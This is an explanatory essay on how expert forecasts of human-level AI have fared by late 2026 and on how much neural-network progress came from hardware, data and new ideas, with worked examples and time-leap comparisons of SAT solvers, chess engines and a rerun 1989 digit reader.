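As of October 2026, none of the surveys' median 50% dates has passed. The earliest is 2030, for the third-grade test. Some of the 10% dates have passed, such as 2025 in Kruel's survey, but this doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong, because a person who gives an event a 10% chance expects it not to happen. Nobody in the Oxford poll gave a 50% date before 2030, so none of the individual 50% dates there has passed either.

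| Forecast | What had to happen | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-09: 50% by 2030 | Solving problems like a third-grade pupil | Met early, at least on written exams |
| AGI-09: 50% by 2040 | Passing the Turing test | Met early for five-minute conversations; disputed for longer ones |
| AGI-09: 50% by 2045 | Nobel-quality science | Open |
| Legg: 50% by 2028 | Human-level AI | Open |
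| Kurzweil: 2029 | Passing a demanding Turing test | Open |
| Kruel's interviewees: 50% by 2035 | Science, mathematics, engineering and programming | Open, and close on a generous reading |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: 50% by 2050 | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Open |
| Nilsson: 50% by 2050 | About 80% of jobs | Open |
| AI@50: more than 50 years | Every aspect of human intelligence | Open until 2056 |
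| Goertzel: ten years from 2006 | A positive singularity, given a great effort | Date passed, but nobody made the effort he asked for |

The Turing test shows how much the definition matters. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and a program, then say which was which. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character, so it passed this version of the test 15 years before the median date. But the AGI-09 interviewers had preferred an hour-long test, and Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor about 2029 gives each judge two hours with each candidate.

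The third-grade test also turned out much as one respondent had warned, with AI reaching the milestone without all the abilities it was meant to represent. By 2023, language models could pass exams meant for far older students but still made mistakes about everyday situations that a child would not make.

It is harder to say whether AI has met Kruel's definition than any of the other general ones. The strongest systems of 2026 are better than most professionals at well-defined problems in mathematics and programming, and his wording allowed for uneven ability. But people still choose most of the research questions and check the results, so whether the systems are "roughly as good as humans" at science depends on how much of a scientist's work one counts. Nilsson's definition is much more clearly unmet, since the jobs it covers include nursing and plumbing.

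At the end of 2011 Legg also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language that it had mostly learned for itself. No single system had all of these by the end of 2019. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato, a single trained network, could describe pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound. Legg's proto-AGI forecast was a few years too early. His main forecast has not yet failed, because the distribution he described puts slightly less than half of its probability before October 2026.

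Hanson's extrapolation has fared worse, at least for some subfields. Between 2004 and 2017, speech recognition error rates on recorded telephone conversations fell from about 15% to about 5%, close to those of human transcribers. That is faster than a steady pace of 5% or 10% of the way to human level every 20 years. The experts he asked may have been right about past progress but not foreseen that it would speed up.

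Experts still don't expect AI to meet the stricter definitions of human-level AI soon. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reported a median expert forecast of 2050 for the year in which more than half of the expert panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming that happens before 2100. AGI here means a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

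The Oxford respondents had also given 2050, fifteen years earlier, but for an easier goal. Their definition set no limit on cost and required a machine to replace an ordinary worker rather than beat an excellent one. The 2026 panel would presumably have given a date earlier than 2050 for that goal. The wait until 2050 fell from 39 years to 24 between the surveys, as it would if the 2011 forecasters had been right so far, but the expected wait for the Oxford goal has presumably fallen further.

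## Neural networks: old ideas that waited for faster machines

In the AGI-09 survey, no approach to general AI, including neural networks, had strong support from more than a few respondents. Yet most of the progress since then has come from neural networks, whose main ideas were already 20 to 50 years old. They still needed faster machines, more data and several newer ideas.

### How a network learns from examples

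A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. It consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function, called its activation function, to the total. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

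The usual way to find good weights is backpropagation. A program starts with random weights and repeats four steps:

1. It computes the network's answer to an example.
2. It measures the error, the gap between that answer and the right one.
3. Working backwards from the last layer, it calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the error.
4. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

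A network with one unit in each of two layers and no activation functions multiplies its input by two weights. If the input is 1 and the weights are 2 and 3, the answer is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. If the right answer is 5 and the error is the square of the difference, the error is 1. Raising the answer slightly would increase the error at a rate of 2. The second weight multiplies the first unit's output of 2, so raising that weight would increase the error at a rate of 2 × 2 = 4. The first weight's effect is multiplied by the second weight, so its rate is 2 × 3 = 6. Subtracting a hundredth of each rate from its weight changes the weights to 1.94 and 2.96. The answer becomes about 5.74, and the error falls to about 0.55.

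Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains that the calculation for each layer reuses the results from the layer after it. One backward pass can therefore cover millions of weights. Nobody has to specify which features of a picture matter, because the hidden units come to represent useful ones as the error falls.

### The parts, 1958 to 1989

*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) described a hypothetical nervous system that could learn to recognise things. The perceptrons that people built had only one layer of adjustable weights, which severely limited what they could learn.

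Suppose a unit should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It switches on if the weights of its active inputs add up to more than a threshold. The threshold can't be below zero, or the unit would be on with no input at all. Each weight must exceed the threshold by itself, because either input alone should switch the unit on. But then the two weights together also exceed it, so the unit switches on when both inputs are on. No suitable weights exist, so a faster computer could not have found any.

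A hidden layer solves this problem. One hidden unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. But Rosenblatt's learning rule could not adjust the hidden units. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) popularised back-propagation, which can. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces earlier versions of the method to 1963 and 1976. Until it became widely known, though, most neural network researchers lacked this idea as well as fast machines.

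Convolutional networks reduced the number of weights. On a picture of 28 by 28 points, a unit connected to every point needs 784 weights. A detector connected to a patch of 5 by 5 points needs 25, and the network can use the same 25 at every position, since a pen stroke looks much the same wherever it is. Kunihiko Fukushima had designed a similar layout by 1982. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) combined it with backpropagation in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. They trained their network on 9,840 handwritten and printed digits. On digits from US postal codes, its error rate was 1% after it rejected about 9% as too doubtful to read.

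### Why the networks did not win earlier

Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, gave his explanation in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. He said computers had been thousands of times too slow and collections of labelled examples hundreds of times too small. Course slides from the University of Waterloo attribute larger figures to him, millions for the computers and thousands for the collections. Neither set of figures is a measurement, but in both versions computing speed and labelled data were lacking.

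The slides also list two mistakes that faster computers alone would not have corrected. Researchers started networks with badly chosen weights and used the wrong activation function. The popular sigmoid function has a slope of at most 1/4, and backpropagation multiplies the correction by this slope at every layer. Unless the weights compensate, the correction shrinks over eight layers by a factor of at least 4^8, or about 65,000, so the early layers hardly learn. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues showed that well-chosen starting weights largely avoided this problem.

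Researchers also had good reason to choose rival methods. Hinton acknowledged that support vector machines, which separate examples into classes with a simpler kind of calculation, worked well in the 1990s. They took less expertise than neural networks, gave repeatable results and had a better theory. They were the right choice for someone with a few thousand examples and a slow workstation.

LeCun's networks succeeded on slow machines, but only on small problems. According to Communications of the ACM, they kept the work manageable by processing about 100 points at a time instead of a whole picture.

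### Graphics processors and handwritten digits

Manufacturers developed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw pictures, mainly for games. An ordinary processor (CPU) carries out complicated instructions a few at a time, while a GPU does simple arithmetic on hundreds of numbers at once. Neural networks mostly need simple arithmetic. Programmers had to express their calculations as drawing operations until 2007, when the manufacturer Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language that let them write the calculations directly.

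In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used one Nvidia GTX 280 graphics card to train networks on unlabelled images. The card was 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core CPU, with the largest gains on the largest networks. A network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks. The comparable networks they found in earlier papers had fewer than 4 million weights.

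The speed also depended on good programming. Multiplying two large tables of numbers took 20 milliseconds, but 99.5% of that time went to moving data on and off the card. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the weights on the card. They demonstrated faster training and hoped that better accuracy would follow.

A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* whether deep networks really failed with plain backpropagation or "just need more training time". They trained networks on the same model of graphics card, without convolution or special starting weights. Their best network had 12 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours. It made 35 mistakes on a standard test of 10,000 digits, or 0.35%, compared with 39 and 40 for the best earlier methods.

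A margin of four digits is weak evidence that the network was better than its rivals, but the result is much stronger evidence that the old algorithm worked. The card did the main calculations about 40 times as fast as a CPU. Without it, the same run would have taken roughly six months, and few researchers would have waited that long to test a method that most of them expected to fail.

Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. But they had slightly stretched and rotated the 60,000 training images before every pass, which gave the network an almost unlimited supply of new examples. Earlier researchers had devised this technique, and without it a network of this size would probably have memorised the original images.

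### AlexNet

Handwritten digits are small and simple. AlexNet, a convolutional network that classified photographs, persuaded most researchers. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered it in the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. AlexNet was wrong 15.3% of the time, and the runner-up was wrong 26.2% of the time.

| Ingredient | What AlexNet used | Where it came from |
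|---|---|---|
| Old ideas | Backpropagation and convolution | The 1980s |
| Recent ideas | A new activation function, and dropout | Mostly the three years before |
| Hardware | Two Nvidia GTX 580 cards for five to six days | Cards for computer games |
| Data | 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories | The web, with labels from paid online workers |

The activation function, the rectified linear unit, outputs zero for negative totals and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope is 1 for every positive total, so it does not shrink the correction passed back through it during training. In a smaller test, a network with this function reached a given error rate six times as fast as one with an older activation function. Dropout randomly switches off half the units in some layers for each training example. This keeps units from depending too closely on each other and makes the network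 less likely to memorise its examples. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, so in effect it used extra compute to get more out of limited data.

A programmer could have written either of these in a few lines in 1989, but the machines and photographs were not available then. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, from the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, puts AlexNet's training compute at about 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP. A workstation doing 10 million operations a second would have needed about 2,000 years. A 2012 CPU would have needed well over a month, which is feasible for one run but far too slow for comparing dozens of designs.

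AlexNet beat the other entries because Krizhevsky and his colleagues chose convolutional networks and made a large one work. Hardware and data can't explain the win, since every team had the same competition photographs and could have bought the same graphics cards.

Further improvement came partly from faster cards and more data, as they expected, but it also took a new idea. In 2015 a group at Microsoft found that a network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on the examples it had trained on. The group added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers, and could then train networks of 152 layers. Their entry cut the error to 3.6%. Hardly anyone could have met the problem before machines became faster.

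### The transformer

The leading translation programs of the mid-2010s were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary after each word. A GPU is badly suited to this because it can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth.

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced the transformer, which processes all the words of its training text at once. Its main operation is attention:

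1. For each word, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers.
2. It compares the word's query with the key of every word, which gives a score for each pair.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It averages the values using those weights, and the result becomes the word's new description.

When processing "it" in "the cup fell off the table because it wobbled", a network might give a weight of 0.7 to "table", 0.2 to "cup" and 0.1 to the other words combined. The network learns from examples how much weight to give each word. A 1,000-word text requires a million comparisons between words, but a GPU can do large numbers of them at once.

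The transformer's attention mechanism dated from 2014, when researchers added it to recurrent networks. Its shortcuts between layers came from computer vision, and backpropagation was much older. The new idea was mainly to drop recurrence and rely on attention, with several sets of queries and keys used in parallel and an added signal for word order.

Vaswani and colleagues trained on the standard 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, so extra data played no part in the result. Their smaller model trained for 12 hours on eight Nvidia P100 cards and scored 27.3 out of 100 on the usual measure of translation quality. The best earlier score was 26.4, from several networks combined, which took about 23 times as much compute to train. The larger model scored 28.4 after three and a half days of training. The new idea clearly reduced the need for compute, though it was a good idea partly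 because it suited GPUs.

### What scaling added

OpenAI then trained transformers to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. This needs no labels, because the right answer is the token that comes next in the text. OpenAI's GPT-2 model of 2019 had 1.5 billion weights. GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion and took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about 14,000 times as much as the larger translation model of 2017.

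GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2. OpenAI also trained smaller versions of GPT-3 on the same amount of text. More compute alone was enough to raise accuracy at adding two-digit numbers from about 50% in the version with 13 billion weights to nearly 100% in the full model.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that such improvements were regular. As compute C increased, the model's prediction error fell in proportion to C^−0.05, provided that the network and its training text grew suitably. Ten times the compute reduced the error by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89. The trend held over many factors of ten, which gave companies a reason to pay for much larger models, but they could not use it to predict which abilities would appear at which level of error.

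Other gains came from changes in method:

- In 2022 DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the weights and read more than four times as much text. It got 67.5% on a broad exam, against Gopher's 60%.
- The same year, OpenAI used people's ratings of answers to train its models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a rated model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.
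- In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had taken a finished language model and trained it further by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Its score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

None of these methods would have helped a small model much. DeepSeek's method, for instance, works only if the starting model sometimes gets the right answer, because otherwise there are no correct answers to reinforce.

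### Text as a limit

DeepMind's results suggested using about 20 tokens of text for each weight. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. A network with N weights therefore needs about 20N tokens and 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. The amount of text grows with the square root of the compute, so 100 times the compute goes with ten times the text.

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. By the formula, a training run of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP would use all of it. That is well over 1,000 times GPT-4's total. Meta trained its Llama 3 models that year on about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as were used for GPT-3.

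Developers can partly get around this limit by training on the same text several times, adding pictures and recordings, or having models produce their own examples. The last option works best where a program can check the result, as with proofs and software. It is much harder to generate reliable examples of good judgement about a business or a patient.

### How slow machines hide good methods

Suppose a hand-designed program has an error rate of 20% however much compute it gets. A learning program starts at 50%, and its error rate falls by a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. After a hundredfold increase, its error rate is still 28%, and researchers with small machines would have dropped it. After a ten-thousandfold increase, its error rate is 16%, which is better than the hand-designed program's.

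Before 2010, deep networks performed poorly partly because computers were too slow to train them well. Raina and colleagues had noticed a related effect in language processing, where simple methods beat more sophisticated ones because researchers could train them on far more text. Still, a poor result on a small machine is usually a sign of a poor method. Researchers can use Kaplan's trends to look for exceptions by training a series of small models and seeing how quickly each method improves as the models grow.

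Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn from rewards), drew a general rule from such cases in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into programs, which helps at first but later holds progress back, and that general methods that can use more computation, namely search and learning, eventually win. He concluded that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run", citing chess, Go, speech and vision as examples.

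Rodney Brooks replied within days that the example from vision partly contradicts Sutton's argument, because convolution builds in the human knowledge that an object remains the same when it moves across the picture. Later research favours Sutton on this point, but only when there is a large amount of training data. In 2020 a Google team tested transformers that had almost no built-in knowledge of images. They did slightly worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million photographs, but as well or better after training on 300 million.

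A more serious weakness is that Sutton chose his cases from methods that succeeded. The General Problem Solver was also a general method based on search, but it failed because of the combinatorial explosion. Researchers still have to find a general method that improves at a useful rate with more computation, and Sutton's rule gives little help in recognising one in advance.

Sara Hooker, then at Google, looked at the type of hardware as well as its speed. She used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. CPUs were poor at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need, and the main AI languages, Lisp and Prolog, suited symbolic programs. She thought this helped keep symbolic AI popular and delayed neural networks by decades.

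The type of machine probably explains only part of that delay. GPUs trained networks about 50 times as fast as CPUs. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro grew 100- to 1,000-fold each decade. At that rate, ordinary progress would have produced the same speedup in six to nine years, though it might have taken longer because single CPUs had begun to improve more slowly. Danny Hillis co-founded Thinking Machines, which sold a highly parallel computer in the 1980s. In an oral history for Web of Stories, he recalled that people ran neural networks on it, but that it was still thousands of times too slow.

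Researchers can also influence what manufacturers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for expected hardware before it is widely available, which also helps create a market for it. That is easier for ideas with an obvious commercial use. Hooker's example of an idea likely to lose out was the capsule network, a design meant to handle rotated objects better, which ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in stages and competes with transformers on chips that manufacturers have optimised for transformers. Nobody knows whether either idea would have won on different chips, and Hooker admitted that such claims are hard to test.

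Hooker also doubted that larger networks would keep producing worthwhile gains. She noted that nearly doubling the size of one image network had raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points, and compared the effort to building "a ladder to the moon". Language models have improved far more since 2020 than that comparison suggested.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

If slow machines hide good ideas, could more or better researchers find those ideas with fewer experiments? Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* to learn whether AI systems that did the work of researchers could speed up AI progress without more computers.

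Their model combines research labour and experimental compute into a single quantity, effective research effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose the two count equally, and a laboratory increases its labour a hundredfold without adding compute. If σ is 2, effective effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it less than doubles, and would do so however much labour was added. If σ is 0, it doesn't rise at all.

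Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If the laboratories responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and employees are probably good substitutes. Their estimate was 2.58.

But experiments also need more compute as models grow, because researchers often have to test an idea near the size of the best current model. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data therefore suggest either that labour can easily replace compute or that it can't replace experiments at all, depending on which of the two is measured.

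The data include only 27 observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every laboratory spent a third as much compute on research as on training in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, so the lower estimate is especially fragile. They deliberately did not choose between the two estimates. Later models have not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute among several possible bottlenecks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves it out of its calculations.

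### Late 2026 and the dispute over scale

The best systems of 2026 do things that few of the researchers surveyed around 2009 expected so soon. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

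Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions but that people can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best system scored about 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working notes. The 37-point difference came from the software, not from a larger network or more training.

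Open-ended research is harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that carrying out experiments is no longer the main difficulty.

Yann LeCun, who built the digit reader of 1989, still thinks a basic idea is missing. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the world behaves, largely from video. He has often pointed out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, at roughly 2 million bytes a second. That is about as much data as the text used to train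 a large language model.

The comparison shows how much information text leaves out, but bytes are a poor measure of what a child learns. One moment of vision is usually almost the same as the last, and people who are blind from birth become as intelligent as anyone else.

Sutton is sceptical too, although many people cite his essay in favour of scaling. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that language models learn to imitate what people write, have no goal in the world, and don't keep learning from what happens to them. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. Training on checkable problems partly answers him, since it gives a model something to succeed or fail at, but it doesn't make the model keep learning once people are using it. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, also disputed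 in September 2026 that Astra was general AI.

Those who expect rapid progress can argue that present systems will help find whatever ideas are missing, even if larger networks alone won't be enough. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI systems improving AI "is starting to happen across the industry". The same month, Anthropic said that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure needs an independent check. Even if it is right, AI systems doing research might soon have to wait for computers to run their experiments, as Moravec said human researchers did in the 1970s.

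## Measuring how much came from hardware and how much from ideas

AlexNet combined old ideas, newer ones, graphics cards and a million labelled photographs, so we can't tell from its victory alone how much each contributed. Researchers have tried to measure this by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. They have also tracked how the amount of computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance changes as methods improve. In many fields, these measurements find ideas and hardware similarly important, but the two contributions are hard to separate because a better idea often helps more on a bigger machine.

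### Logic solvers twenty years apart

A time leap test runs both old and new software on both old and new hardware. Running the old programs on a new computer shows what faster hardware would have achieved without better ideas, and the reverse shows what better ideas would have achieved on the old machines.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran the test on programs that solve the satisfiability problem, known as SAT. These programs take a logical formula and look for a true or false value for each variable that makes the whole formula true. For example, "(p or q) and (not p or q) and (not q or r)" is true if q and r are both true. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 combinations of values, so this is another case of the combinatorial explosion.

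The three old solvers dated from 1996 to 2003 and the three new ones from 2016 to 2019. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one was a server bought in 2019. Each solver got 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the average share of formulas that the three solvers in each group solved.

| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
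|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| New solvers | 46.8% | 95.5% |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. But the two groups tie at 124 out of 200 formulas if we count every formula that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

The new computer alone added 13.7 percentage points and the new solvers alone added 20.5, for a sum of 34.2. Together they added 69.2, about twice as much. The share credited to hardware therefore depends on which upgrade is counted first, and neither order is more correct. Hardware gets 13.7 of the 69.2 points, or 20%, if the computer is counted first, and 48.7 points, or 70%, if the solvers are.

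The result also depends on which programs count as old. All three old solvers could already learn from contradictions, by working out which of their choices had caused one and adding a rule against that combination. Two solvers built on the earlier approach, from 1998 and 2000, solved only 9 and 19 formulas on the 2019 computer. Glucose, the best of the new solvers on old hardware, solved 106 on the 1999 computer. If Fichte and colleagues had used the earlier solvers as the old ones, the comparison would have clearly favored ideas over hardware.

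However, the formulas probably favoured the new solvers. The formulas came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often used them to tune their programs.

MapleSat19, which won the main solver competition of 2019, did surprisingly badly on the old computer. It solved 195 formulas on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, fewer than the 93 that Siege, a solver from 2003, solved on the new one. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. If so, part of the apparent improvement in software came from fitting it to better hardware.

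### Chess programs on slower computers

Chess allows a finer measurement because players have numerical ratings. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available points. Kasparov's rating was about 2,850 when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how slow a computer could be and still reach that level with a modern program. He used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs without a neural network. He limited how many positions it could examine and had it play thousands of games against faster versions of itself. He then used old benchmark results, rather than tests on the old computers themselves, to work out which machines could have examined that many positions in tournament time.

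Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, and an ordinary 486 desktop computer from 1994 managed about 70. So with later ideas, a desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue did. Moravec had rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS, some 40,000 times as much, but that comparison is very rough because Deep Blue used special chess chips. Hippke himself estimated that modern algorithms reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress.

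McCarthy was therefore right that a better-designed program would need far less computation than Deep Blue, although Stockfish 8 still works mainly by search and doesn't divide a position into parts the way McCarthy thought people do. Some old computers were still too slow. A PDP-10 ran at about 1 MIPS, 70 times too slow to play at Kasparov's level, and Hippke found that the advantage of modern algorithms shrinks on very slow machines. He also kept the program's memory constant, which may overstate how well computers of that age would have played.

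He tried the reverse test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021), running Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, on a modern computer against a current version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. This shows that it was worse but not by how much, because estimating the rating gap requires at least an occasional draw.

Hippke therefore compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older one needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. Better software was thus equivalent to five doublings of computing power and better hardware to three, so software provided about 63% of the gain. Using rating points instead, he estimated software's share at 50 to 70%. He tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less. The newer version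 also contains a small neural network for judging positions, and the comparison leaves out the computing used to train it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had asked for the reverse test. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) separated three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. To isolate the third, he proposed measuring the software gain at two levels of play. A new program might beat an old one with 1% of the old hardware, a 100-fold gain. But to match the new program on new hardware, the old program might need 10,000 times as much computing. The software gain would then be 100-fold by the first measure and 10,000-fold by the second, and the difference would come from adaptation.

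Christiano also warned that people had used large computers to discover some of what modern chess programs contain, for example by having programs play huge numbers of games. Counting those discoveries as better software would overstate how much programmers' own ideas achieved.

### The digit reader of 1989, rerun in 2022

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt the 1989 version of Yann LeCun's neural network for reading handwritten digits. The original had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network then misread 5.0% of 2,007 new digits.

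The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy substituted shrunken digits from a later collection. His copy of the 1989 program trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, some 3,000 times as fast as the original, and misread 4.1% of the digits. The small difference in accuracy probably comes from the substituted digits and from details that the old paper left out. The extra speed did not make the network more accurate, and training it longer on the same digits hardly helped, so the old program had no good way to use a faster computer.

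He then kept the network at its original size and applied ideas from the following 33 years:

- a different measure of error and a newer rule for adjusting the weights cut the mistakes from 82 to 72;
- shifting each training image by up to one point, so that the network saw more variety, cut them to 43;
- dropout, together with the activation function that AlexNet used, cut them to 32.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites this 60% reduction as evidence of how much training techniques have contributed. The new version would have been practical to train in 1989. It needed 80 passes over the digits instead of 23, which would have lengthened the original run from three days to almost twelve.

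Karpathy also trained both versions on 50,000 digits to see what more data would have done. The table gives the share of new digits they misread.

| | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Methods of 2022 | 1.59% | 1.25% |

Here the gains roughly multiply. New methods left 39% of the errors, and more data left 67%. If the two effects were independent, together they would leave 26% of the errors, for an error rate of 1.07%, which is close to the actual 1.25%.

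This is strong evidence that missing ideas held back a small digit reader, but weaker evidence that researchers in 1989 could have had those ideas. At twelve days a run, a group with one workstation could have tried about 30 versions in a year. Karpathy could try one every few minutes, and he already knew which techniques had worked for others.

Some of the best later ideas were no use in a network as small as the one from 1989. Karpathy built a tiny transformer with about as many weights and could not get it to match the old design. He also noted that the shortcuts between layers, which made very deep image networks possible, mostly help in much larger models. A researcher using 1989 machines would have had good reason to drop both ideas.

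### Other fields

Chess and SAT may not be typical of other fields. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected evidence on SAT solving, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. Overall, it estimated that gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware, which means algorithms had provided between a third and a half of the total.

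The fields varied a good deal. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs had gained about one rank a year for three decades. Hardware accounted for about half of the improvement in each. Some methods for planning problems had doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware. The record for the largest number factored had grown by 5.5 digits a year while computing power rose ten-thousand-fold, and Grace could not tell how much of that progress came from hardware.

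She advised readers to treat these figures as optimistic. People are more likely to write about problems where progress has been fast, and easily measured abilities may improve faster than others because developers aim at them. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced these biases by surveying more than 100 important families of algorithms. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, 30 to 43% of them improved faster than hardware on problems with a million items, while many others hardly improved.

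Grace also found that progress in machine learning, measured in percentage points of accuracy, had slowed sharply over recent decades, although progress on some vision tasks had just sped up. She published this a year after AlexNet. The field's past trend was evidently not a reliable guide to its next few years.

### Effective compute

Time leap tests need old programs that still run, and they produce only a few data points. For neural networks, researchers more often use effective compute, which is the amount of compute that the methods of some starting year would have needed to get the same result. The formula is E = A × C, where E is effective compute, C is the physical compute used in training, and A is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 for the starting year's methods.

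To estimate A, researchers fix a score and compare how much compute old and new methods need to reach it. If a method from the starting year needs 10^20 FLOP and a method from two years later needs 2.5 × 10^19, A has risen from 1 to 4, doubling each year. A laboratory that uses the newer method and has ten times as much physical compute has 40 times as much effective compute.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained later image networks until each matched their own rerun of AlexNet, and counted the operations each used. The rerun had the right object among its five guesses for 79.1% of photographs. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it used half as many operations on each pass through the photographs and needed 22 times fewer passes. The compute required had fallen by a factor of 1.7 a year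 for seven years. Over the same period, Moore's law at its original rate would have made computing 11 times cheaper.

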